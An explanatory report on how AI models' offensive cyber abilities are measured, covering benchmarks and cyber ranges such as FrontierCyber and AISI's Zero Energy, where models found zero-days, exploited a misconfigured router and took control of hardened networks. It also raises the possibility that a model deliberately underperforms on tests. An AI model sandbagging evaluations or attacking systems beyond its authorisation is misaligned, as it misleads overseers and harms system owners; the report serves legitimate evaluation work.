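Leakage is less likely to explain Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the recent flaws, since people had probably published little about them when OpenAI trained either model. The lead is therefore better evidence of progress than the perfect score.

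Astra also discovered two zero-days during this test and used them in one of its attacks. OpenAI designed the test to measure how well a model can exploit a flaw someone else has found, but here the model's success depended partly on its own discoveries.

A version built from recent flaws is useful for only a limited time. Models trained in 2027 may have read about all 20 flaws, so OpenAI would have to rebuild the test again.

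### Saturation

noze writes that OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench because the original no longer told models apart. That is saturation, which is a different problem from the contamination that OpenAI itself gave as the reason. A test can saturate without any leakage if the models have learned to do everything in it. Keeping a test secret protects it from leakage but not from saturation.

AISI has a set of self-contained tasks that it uses mostly to track how fast models improve. Six of them would take a human expert at least eight hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which it considers low. When it removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth task every time too.

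AISI keeps the limit partly because success rates without it are too high to be informative. The limit keeps the test useful for longer, but it also changes what the test measures. A model that scores higher under a tight limit may only be more efficient, and the score understates what an attacker with more money could do with the same model.

The alternative is to make harder tasks. Evaluators can plant flaws that are harder to find, but they are limited by their own ability to invent them. Real products provide difficult targets that no evaluator had to design.

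### FrontierCyber

Irregular created its FrontierCyber benchmark because many established tests rely on documented flaws, artificial targets or known solutions. Each challenge sets a fixed objective involving current, off-the-shelf software or hardware. In one, the agent controlled an app on an up-to-date phone. The app had permission to read text messages but not to change them, yet the agent altered a particular message.

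Because the objective is specific, Irregular can verify a success without knowing a solution in advance. Lin and colleagues had no such objectives on the university network, so they had to assess every report individually. But an agent can also infer from a fixed objective what kind of weakness would be useful, which makes the work somewhat less open-ended than an ordinary penetration test.

In some FrontierCyber challenges, agents can succeed by exploiting a known vulnerability in a realistic configuration, without finding a zero-day. A success therefore means that the agent successfully attacked a real product, but not necessarily that it discovered a new vulnerability.

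In its first published test of GPT-5.6 Sol, Irregular reported that the model solved 19 of 197 challenges. Irregular later compared the model with GPT-6 Astra on a set of 226 challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86. The change from 19 to 34 does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol improved, because the sets were different. The table gives Irregular's success rates on the later set.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
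|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate hardly varied across the first three levels. A challenge's difficulty is hard to predict when nobody knows the solution. Irregular estimates it before the runs and adjusts the estimate afterwards, using the models' solutions and partial progress.

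The failures are also hard to interpret, because some of the targets may have no exploitable flaw. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, or 38%, but if 100 of them were impossible, for example, it solved 86 of the 126 possible ones, or 68%. Nobody knows how many were impossible, so neither percentage is comparable to an exam mark.

Astra, a later model, solved at least 52 challenges that GPT-5.6 Sol had not, which proves that those challenges had a way in. A future model may solve some of the 140 that Astra failed.

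Irregular also gave both models its atomic challenges. In the part on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Astra succeeded in 100% of attempts on average and GPT-5.6 Sol in 85%. FrontierCyber shows a much larger difference between the models, and its scores leave a lot of room for improvement. The two suites differ in their targets as well as in whether a solution is known to exist, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of planting a solution.

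### The search behind some of the successes

GPT-5.6 Sol made one of its discoveries on a current phone with the latest security updates, choosing for itself where to look. According to Irregular, the model listed the installed applications, then worked methodically through the system components that handle files and media, building its own software to examine them. It found a flaw that lets a malicious app read or change other apps' files. In late 2025, Irregular had described models that struggled to decide what to test next.

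GPT-5.6 Sol also found a zero-day in a widely used database. Irregular estimates that an experienced practitioner would normally need several days to find and exploit it. But GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe of the flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, so although the flaws were new to the products' maintainers, finding them was not evidence of progress since GPT-5.5.

Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including one in a common browser. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge, so an attack on an ordinary installation would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

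Irregular concludes that Astra could be a meaningful risk to real systems, although Astra failed against fully hardened targets. Irregular does not specify which targets it counts as fully hardened. The result shows only that Astra failed under Irregular's conditions. It is compatible with Astra's success against a hardened browser in OpenAI's tests, where OpenAI's experts supervised a long effort against a few chosen targets.

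### AISI's own systems as a target

AISI has also let models attack its live systems, where nobody had planted any flaws. Several models found and exploited critical flaws that its staff had not known about and have since repaired. AISI reports that the most capable models combined several flaws to move through the network and reach data they were not authorized to see.

AISI got the largest number of serious-looking reports by having models read its source code, but these were also the least reliable. An experienced engineer who knew the code found that many of the problems were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate compromises by AISI's developers. An outsider would have had trouble recognising this from the reports, so the person checking a model's findings may need to understand both security and the system.

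A live system is a realistic target, but other evaluators cannot repeat the test, and AISI has fixed the flaws. To compare models, AISI mainly uses cyber ranges, which it can restore to their original state before each run.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range The Last Ones is the clearest example of a planted route on a large scale. It has 32 steps, from first surveying the network to taking complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish them. The Decoder describes a network of about 20 machines in four sections, in which the agent starts without login details and has to reach a protected database.

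SpecterOps, which also builds ranges for testing AI, advertises scenarios based on attacks its staff have carried out on real clients. *Cyber Ranges for AI* calls them "greatest hits". Such a range is realistic in that real companies have had the same weaknesses. But a model's training data may describe every technique it needs. The route may still be new, but the model then only has to recognise where each technique applies and combine them.

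In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, so the seven failed ones averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in six of ten attempts. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The Decoder had reported two, but AISI's own figure is the better one to use.

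| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not completed | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No figure given |

A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

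Both ranges simulate small networks without the defensive software or staff that many companies have. The agent starts with access to the network. AISI had expected ranges like these to become too easy to show differences between the best models, and it began building harder ones.

### How AISI built and ran Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether models can find and exploit a way into a company network where nobody has intentionally planted one. SpecterOps helped build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The work took five months.

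The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Zorz describes three separate Active Directory environments, one each for corporate systems, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most powerful accounts. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and its machines run software that tries to detect and block attacks.

Each agent started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details for it. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research environment. To prove it had done so, it had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator's account. AISI gave the agents only this objective and switched off their internet access.

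Like a CTF flag, the hash gives a clear result that software can check. But because no one had planted a route to it, AISI could not be sure that any agent could reach it. If all the models had failed, AISI would not have known whether the network was secure or the models were too weak.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

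| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time to succeed | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

Both Astra models cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it was faster. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines cited that run, which was about three times as fast as the median.

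Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. The comparison does not show how long human attackers would have taken.

### Signs of research in the runs

AISI writes that the Astra models did "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. When they lacked a suitable tool, they built one or repaired a broken one. Zorz reports that their work drew on cryptography and detailed knowledge of operating systems and network protocols.

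This closely resembles the flaw hypothesis methodology, and repairing the tools is a form of troubleshooting. GPT-6.2 Astra worked this way for a median of more than 15 hours.

AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. The change in the test may partly explain it. An agent on The Last Ones could succeed by applying familiar techniques along a planted route, so it had less reason to experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy supports AISI's view that the models also differ. AISI could check this further by running an Astra model on The Last Ones to see whether it still experiments when it doesn't need to.

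The description is also only qualitative, and the twelve successes could have come from either efficient searching or persistence. A count of the hypotheses the models tested, and of how many they dropped after contrary evidence, would show which it was.

### What Zero Energy left out

The network's protective software worked automatically, but no person or AI monitored its alerts or responded to them. A security team might have noticed an intruder during a 15-hour attack and cut off the machine the intruder was using. The result does not show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once someone began looking for them.

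AISI also turned off a group of Windows security features because they did not work well with the way it simulated the machines. One of them, Credential Guard, helps protect stored login secrets. Attackers often steal these to move between machines, so turning off the features may have made the task easier.

The software lacked security updates issued from September 2026 onwards, though AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Those updates might have closed some of the weaknesses. Although no route was planted, the software's makers may already have known about some of the flaws the models used. Many real organisations take longer than this to update, so the missing updates do not make the range unrealistic.

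The network was small, and all of it ran on the company's own machines. Zorz quotes AISI as saying that this is unusual, because most organisations use cloud services to manage accounts and security. Zero Energy also had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a large company. These differences could make the range easier or harder than a real network. An intruder in a large company has more to search through, but also more chances to find a careless employee or a neglected server.

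The goal was also narrow, because an agent succeeded once it had the administrator's password hash. A criminal would still have to find and copy valuable data, or disrupt the company's work, without being stopped. As with a CTF flag, the agents had no reason to look for other weaknesses once they had the hash.

AISI ran all these tests with cyber safeguards off, and it did not test how much the models would help a human attacker.

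### What the router mistake does to the result

The most awkward limitation was a router that AISI had set up incorrectly. AISI had intended the agents to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and use these to reach the internal network. Instead, the router let the agents make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services directly.

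The models still had no login details and had to defeat the internal defences. AISI describes their starting position as assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. Many professional tests start this way because a client may want to know how much damage an intruder could do after getting in.

The accident therefore does little to weaken the conclusion that the models can go from a foothold to administrative control of a hardened network. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that this part was still difficult, assuming it faced the same faulty router.

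The result is much weaker evidence that the models could complete the whole attack from outside. If they could get past the outer machines only half the time, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in about six of its 12 runs instead of all of them. The real probability of getting past those machines could be anywhere from near zero to near one, and the published runs give no way to estimate it.

In Zero Energy, the models skipped much of the first part of the attack. This gap matters because AISI said that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, and one of OpenAI's two conditions for that rating concerns attacks that a model carries out "end-to-end".

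A wrongly configured router is arguably the kind of weakness a test without a planted route should contain, since nobody put it there on purpose and real companies make similar mistakes. Exploiting it counts in the models' favour as evidence that they can use a weakness the builders overlooked, but it doesn't show whether they can get past the outer defences that AISI designed, because the mistake let them avoid those defences.

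AISI plans to start some agents outside the network and others with a foothold inside it in the next version of the range, Thesis9 reports. If a model succeeds in nearly all runs from the inside but few from the outside, the outer defences are stopping it. If it does equally well from both, the router mistake probably made little difference to the first result.

### After a model finds a way in

AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer, but models solved it the first time it was used. AISI already cannot distinguish the two Astra models by success rate, so it has to compare their times and costs.

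The range still separates them from GPT-5.6 Sol, and probably from others. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published a week later, describes tests of those two models on three other new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. The two models performed about equally well, but neither completed AISI's hardest range, which is presumably Zero Energy.

A test without a planted solution also changes once a model has solved it. AISI now knows at least one way into Zero Energy. If it leaves the weaknesses in place, future models will face a range with a known solution, so the task will be more like an exam. They may learn the route in training if someone publishes it in enough detail. If AISI repairs the weaknesses, it will again not know whether there is a way in, but scores from the old and new versions won't be comparable.

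FrontierCyber has the same problem, because Irregular reports the zero-days it finds to the companies responsible for the software. Once a company publishes a fix, a flaw that was unknown during one test is public by the next. To address this when comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, Irregular tested both on the same snapshot of the benchmark.

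## Time limits, repeated attempts and human comparisons

A certification exam gives every candidate the same number of hours. This is a reasonable way to compare people with each other, but an hour limits an AI agent differently.

### What a clock limits

A limit on tokens, steps or money is a better measure of an agent's effort than a time limit. People get tired, need sleep and can only do one thing at a time, but an agent can run all night, and an evaluator can run twenty copies of it at once. If the copies work for an hour, the evaluator pays for twenty hours of work even though only one hour has passed.

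People remember what they have already tried, but an evaluator can restart an AI agent with an empty memory as often as the budget allows. The new run loses anything useful the agent had learned, but also any mistaken idea that was holding it back.

Agents have their own problems with long sessions. Anthropic entered its Claude models in seven security competitions in 2025. In one, a server displayed an animated aquarium, drawn in text characters, whenever anyone logged in. The fish filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once). Software then summarised the session for a fresh copy of Claude, but the goal of logging in was lost.

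Rankings can depend heavily on the time limit. In a contest for about 180 teams from technology companies, Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th.

A very short time limit can also hide ability. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes agents that had 15 minutes to attack and defend machines. One agent found ways to take full control of a machine but ran out of time before capturing a flag.

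### Budgets and the cost of a success

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular tested how much a larger budget helps. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. Models from November 2025 made better use of the extra budget than older models did. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Five runs of 10 million tokens are therefore not equivalent to one run of 50 million.

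Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate in AISI's tests by about the same number of percentage points, so each gain cost twice as much as the last. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, to help decide when more spending is worthwhile. The table uses invented numbers and assumes every run spends its whole budget.

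| Limit per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2% | $50 |
| $5 | 20% | $25 |
| $20 | 40% | $50 |

AISI and Irregular found the same pattern on their difficult tasks. Most runs with a small budget end before the agent can finish, but much of the extra money in a very large budget is spent on runs in which the agent has already made a mistake it can't recover from.

In this example, the $5 limit has the lowest cost per success, but the $20 limit shows more of what the agent can do. An attacker who wants to break into one particular company may not care about saving money, so evaluators should report success rates at several budgets, not just the most economical one.

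At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. These figures cover only the model. Software can check a flag almost for free, but an expert may need hours to check the findings from an open-ended test, so leaving out the expert's time would make open-ended work look cheaper than it is.

### RAND's two studies

The research organisation RAND gave the same challenges first to people with chatbots and then to agents. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the first study, a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI. Both groups attempted three attack chains, each covering an attack from beginning to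 end.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Most of the estimated effects on completion were small enough to be due to chance. Safeguards also limited the help participants got, as half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer them.

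In the second study in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The people in the first study had eight hours. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving them all cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process got stuck.

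The later study used newer models and let them run commands themselves, whereas the models in the earlier study advised a person who carried out each step. RAND's results do not show which change mattered more. Testing the 2025 models as agents would help to separate the two effects.

The first study measured how well people did with a chatbot, and their results turned out to be a poor guide to what AI could do in another set-up. The second study describes capabilities as of April 2026, so when RAND published the first study in May, commercially available agents could already solve the challenges that had defeated its participants.

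Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. This is plausible given how simple the prompts were, but the researchers operated the agents themselves and did not repeat the trial with novices. The targets were also vulnerable systems that nobody was defending, so the studies do not show how the agents would do against a security team or on a system that might have no flaw. RAND recommends that future tests include active defenders.

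### Human teams and AI-assisted teams

In March 2026, the training company Hack The Box published a comparison of human teams and teams with AI agents. The data came from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour CTF competition the company held in November 2025. According to its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, 958 human teams and 120 AI teams attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. People supervised the AI teams' agents, so the results do not show what agents can do alone.

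The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. But among teams that attempted a challenge, 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human teams.

Hack The Box also reports that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human teams. It divided the AI solve rate by the human rate for each challenge and averaged the ratios. A challenge that 2% of AI teams and 0.2% of human teams solved would contribute a ratio of 10, although hardly anyone solved it. Among teams that had solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a much smaller difference.

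In the top 5% of each group, the AI teams' advantage in solve rate fell to 1.69 times. The top 5% of 120 teams is only six, so this figure could easily have been different in another competition.

Hack The Box compared median solving times for each challenge and found that AI teams were about 1.4 times as fast as human teams overall and about four times as fast in the top 5%. But Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported in March that AI teams were slightly slower on average across all teams. Both could be true if a few AI teams took a very long time, since this would raise an average much more than a median.

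Both comparisons leave out teams that never solved the challenge. If AI helps a weak team finish after 60 hours, that slow time counts in the AI group's figures, but a similar human-only team that gives up is not counted. The overall figures may therefore understate how much AI speeds up a typical team.

Scores also depend on whether flags or challenges are counted. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports that an AI system called CAI won the event with 41 of 45 flags. This is probably the team that Hack The Box credits with 32 of 36 challenges, since a challenge can contain more than one flag.

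Comparing AI with unaided people is also becoming harder. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that 17 of the top 25 teams at Hack The Box's 2026 competition for business security teams had registered an account for an AI agent. Across the whole competition, 54 teams had agent accounts, which earned only 4.6% of all points. Hack The Box notes in *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* that the presence of these accounts near the top does not prove that agents made the leading teams better. Still, an evaluator who used the winners' times as a human baseline would no longer be measuring people alone.

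### Time horizons

A time horizon measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take people. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software tasks, and others have applied it to hacking. Evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human specialist, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%.

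The usual curve, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe it, is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and log without a subscript is the natural logarithm. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. At 50% the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. If α is 4 and β is 0.8, for example, the 50% horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. The same model's 80% horizon is only about 10 minutes. A horizon therefore means little without its success rate.

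The time horizon calculation does not include the time the model takes. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to break into Zero Energy, but this does not mean it has a 15-hour time horizon.

The table's three estimates for cyber tasks come, in order, from Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*; AISI; and Lyptus Research, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

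| Source | Models | Limit per task | Success rate | Horizon | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Best models of mid-2025 | Up to 25 tool calls | 50% | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 million tokens | 80% | 16 minutes | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 2 million tokens | 50% | About 3 hours | 5.7 months |

The horizons are not directly comparable because the tasks, limits and success rates differ. The doubling times are closer to each other, which suggests the growth was real, though its exact speed is uncertain.

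These figures are already out of date. AISI made its doubling-time estimate in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend. They solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, which take a human up to 12 hours, so AISI could not tell how long a task would have to be before they began to fail. Measuring the stronger models released since then would require longer tasks.

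### Whose time to use

A horizon also depends on which people the evaluators timed. For the 40 tasks from Cybench, Peters mostly used the time of the first team to solve each one in the original competition. These teams included some of the best in the world. Faster people make a task count as shorter, which lowers the model's horizon. Peters suggests this may explain much of the difference between the 6-minute horizon for hacking and the roughly one-hour horizon METR had found for software.

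METR pays people to attempt its tasks, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that these bonuses lower the measured times. But the people METR hires are new to each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelance contractor could finish in two hours, and says that someone who knew the project might be much faster. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* reports that on some problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's regular maintainers.

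In security testing, it is often right to compare an AI agent with people who are new to the network, because outside attackers and hired penetration testers do not know it either. But a company deciding whether an agent could replace its own security staff should compare it with people who know the company's systems.

Some human completion times are estimates. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for rating the best models.

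### Tasks of equal length

A more basic objection is that two tasks can take people equally long and still require different abilities. One may consist of many familiar steps, while the other may need hours of searching and diagnosis before a two-minute attack.

METR combines human times by taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which can hide this difference. For two people, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their times. Suppose two people each take 100 minutes to write a program. On a second task, one person guesses where a flaw is and finishes in 10 minutes, while the other follows several false leads and takes 1,000. Both tasks have a length of 100 minutes, because the square root of 10 times 1,000 is 100. If a third person gave up on the second task, its length would stay the same, because failed attempts do not count.

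Peters suggests that hacking may be harder for models than software tasks of the same length. Hacking often involves long exploration with little feedback, and one wrong step can ruin an attack without any sign of what went wrong. This explanation is plausible, but Peters did not test it, and the difference in human baselines could produce the same result.

Some evidence suggests that the time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the models. A model whose time horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

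Rankings also depended on the type of task when AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short, self-contained tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. The ranges differ from the short tasks in several ways, so searching may not be the reason for the difference in results.

Evaluators could test the objection by comparing how models do on tasks that take humans about the same time but require different amounts of searching. If models did much worse on the search-heavy tasks, a single time horizon would be misleading. This test would work only for tasks with a known solution. If a system may have no flaw, there is no completion time to measure, so a time horizon cannot describe the most open-ended part of security work.

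### What repeated attempts add

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of breaking into a system on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails five runs in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one success is about 83%. An evaluator could truthfully report the agent's success rate as 30% or 83%, depending on whether it gets one attempt or five.

This calculation applies to a single task. Different mixes of success rates on individual tasks can produce the same 30% average, and extra attempts help more with some mixes than with others.

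| How the 30% average arises | At least one success in five runs | Success in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| A 30% chance on every task | 83% | 0.2% |
| A 60% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 49% | 4% |
| Certain success on 30% of tasks, none on the rest | 30% | 30% |

METR's data suggest that real results are often closer to the bottom row than the simple calculation implies. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of sets of repeated runs by the same model on the same task, the runs all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent and their chance of success had depended only on how long the task takes a human, this would have happened in only about 60% of sets. Evaluators should therefore measure the success rate over five attempts directly instead of calculating it from an average over many tasks.

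The success rate that matters depends on how an agent is used. An attacker may need only one success, but a company that relies on an agent to test its systems every week needs it to succeed nearly every time. Merlet Echavarría analysed METR's data and found that the 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success, was about 2.3 times shorter when the agent had to succeed in all four runs than for a single run (cited in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*).

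Runs are independent only if the evaluator restores the target between them. In RAND's second study, one model used progress another model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. Real attackers may be unable to repeat an attempt under the same conditions because a failed attack can alert defenders.

### How much ten or twelve runs can show

A success rate from a few runs is only a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result. If the runs are independent and have the same chance of success, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

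For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower end of the interval is about 74%. An agent with a true success rate of 74% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 2.5% of the time (0.74¹²), so a lower rate would make the result very surprising. The same method gives these intervals:

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 0% | 0% to 26% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
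| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |

Small differences between models mean very little when each model has only a few runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. These results could not show which model was better, and AISI's later figure for GPT-5.5 was also 3 of 10. Even 30 successes in 100 runs would leave a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 40%.

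Uncertainty about the success rate also makes the cost per success uncertain. If each run costs $10 and 3 of 10 succeed, the cost per success is about $33. But given the interval for the success rate, the long-run cost per success could be anywhere from about $15 to $150.

These intervals describe what would happen if the evaluator repeated the same test. More runs on one network would narrow the interval, but evaluators need to test more networks to learn how the agent would do on a different one. In Ho's small student pilot, *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of 11 known flaws on a business website but only 2 of 10 in a simulated water-treatment plant. Claude Haiku found 7 on the website and 8 in the plant. Each model had one run per system, so chance may explain part of the difference.

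### What to report

AISI recommends that evaluators disclose their limits on tokens, steps, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a tight budget. To make a result interpretable, a report should include:

- **Budget:** the limits on each run, what the runs actually cost, and how many copies worked at once.
- **Attempts:** the number of runs and successes on each task, including any runs the evaluators excluded, and whether they restored the target between runs.
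- **Scaffold:** the software and tools the agent had, and how the software handled a full context window.
- **Hints:** everything the agent knew about the target at the start, and any help it received from people during the run.
- **Stopping rule:** when each run ended, and how the evaluators decided how many runs to do. If they stop at the first success, an agent with a 30% chance per run has a 30% chance of a perfect record of one out of one.
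- **Human baseline:** who the people were, how well they knew the system, whether they used AI, how long they had, how many failed, and which times were only estimates.

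## Combining exam-style and open-ended tests

Exam-style tasks leave out much of what makes security work difficult, but without them evaluators would struggle to interpret open-ended results. AISI, Irregular and OpenAI use both kinds of test and have to decide how to divide their resources between them.

### What exam-style tasks are good for

Exam-style tasks are cheap to run and mark, so an evaluator can run them enough times to tell a real difference between two models from chance. On the university network, each agent ran only once.

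The evaluator can also give next year's model exactly the same problem, which is rarely possible on a live network.

A narrow task can isolate one skill. Rodriguez and colleagues confine some of their tasks to a single service or machine so that they can precisely measure the ability to exploit a flaw. Wiz and Irregular also needed the agents' results on single websites to show that choosing between sites was a separate difficulty.

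A model's failure is also easier to interpret when a human tester has solved the same task, because the evaluators at least know that the target can be breached. The FrontierCyber challenges that GPT-6 Astra failed may have been impossible, and the evaluators cannot rule this out.

A capable model's failure on an easy test is especially informative. Suppose a model that can break into a hardened network fails a beginner's puzzle about a login page. It may have refused, its tools may have been broken, or it may have deliberately underperformed. Until the evaluators know which, they have reason to distrust its other low scores too. A saturated test is therefore still useful as a quick check that the model and its scaffold are working normally.

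### The criticism that public tests cover only the basics

David Slater of Armadin told Axios in July 2026 that current tests measure only the fundamentals. He also said that his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, Armadin considered these benchmarks "useless". Axios also cites a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to stay difficult for years are becoming saturated within months.

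Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so it benefits if customers distrust public benchmarks. Its agents also had extra training and help from human experts. If the training resembled the benchmarks, the scores would overstate the agents' general ability. But Slater is right about saturation, as AISI's experience with its longest tasks shows.

Slater wants tests to measure longer attacks in settings that resemble real company systems, and to record how much effort or money the attacks take. Zero Energy has since done some of this, but nobody was defending against the attacks. His complaint that evaluators are far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous "in a real environment" is weaker than in July, but still partly holds.

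Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that existing benchmarks also miss critical steps of an attack, such as combining several exploits and keeping remote control of machines after a break-in. Making CTF puzzles harder would not fill these gaps, so evaluators need a way to decide which abilities to test.

### Choosing tasks by what an attack costs

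In Google DeepMind's framework, evaluators identify stages of an attack that take a lot of resources today but could take fewer with AI, then select tasks that test those stages.

Rodriguez and colleagues first assembled a set of typical attacks. They analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had recorded across more than 20 countries, along with data on other security incidents. They chose seven attack patterns for being common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI:

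- phishing, which uses deceptive messages
- malware, such as ransomware
- denial of service, which overloads a system so that nobody can use it
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which sends unauthorised commands to a website's database
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which makes a website run an attacker's code in visitors' browsers

The researchers then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or expertise from attackers. They used detailed records of past break-ins and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage was relative to the others in historical cases.

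Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker spends $60,000 on finding a flaw, $30,000 on avoiding detection and $10,000 on writing convincing emails. An AI that wrote the emails for free would save the attacker 10% of the total, while one that halved the cost of finding the flaw would save 30%. An evaluator who can run only one test should probably test how well a model finds flaws, even if current models are better at writing emails.

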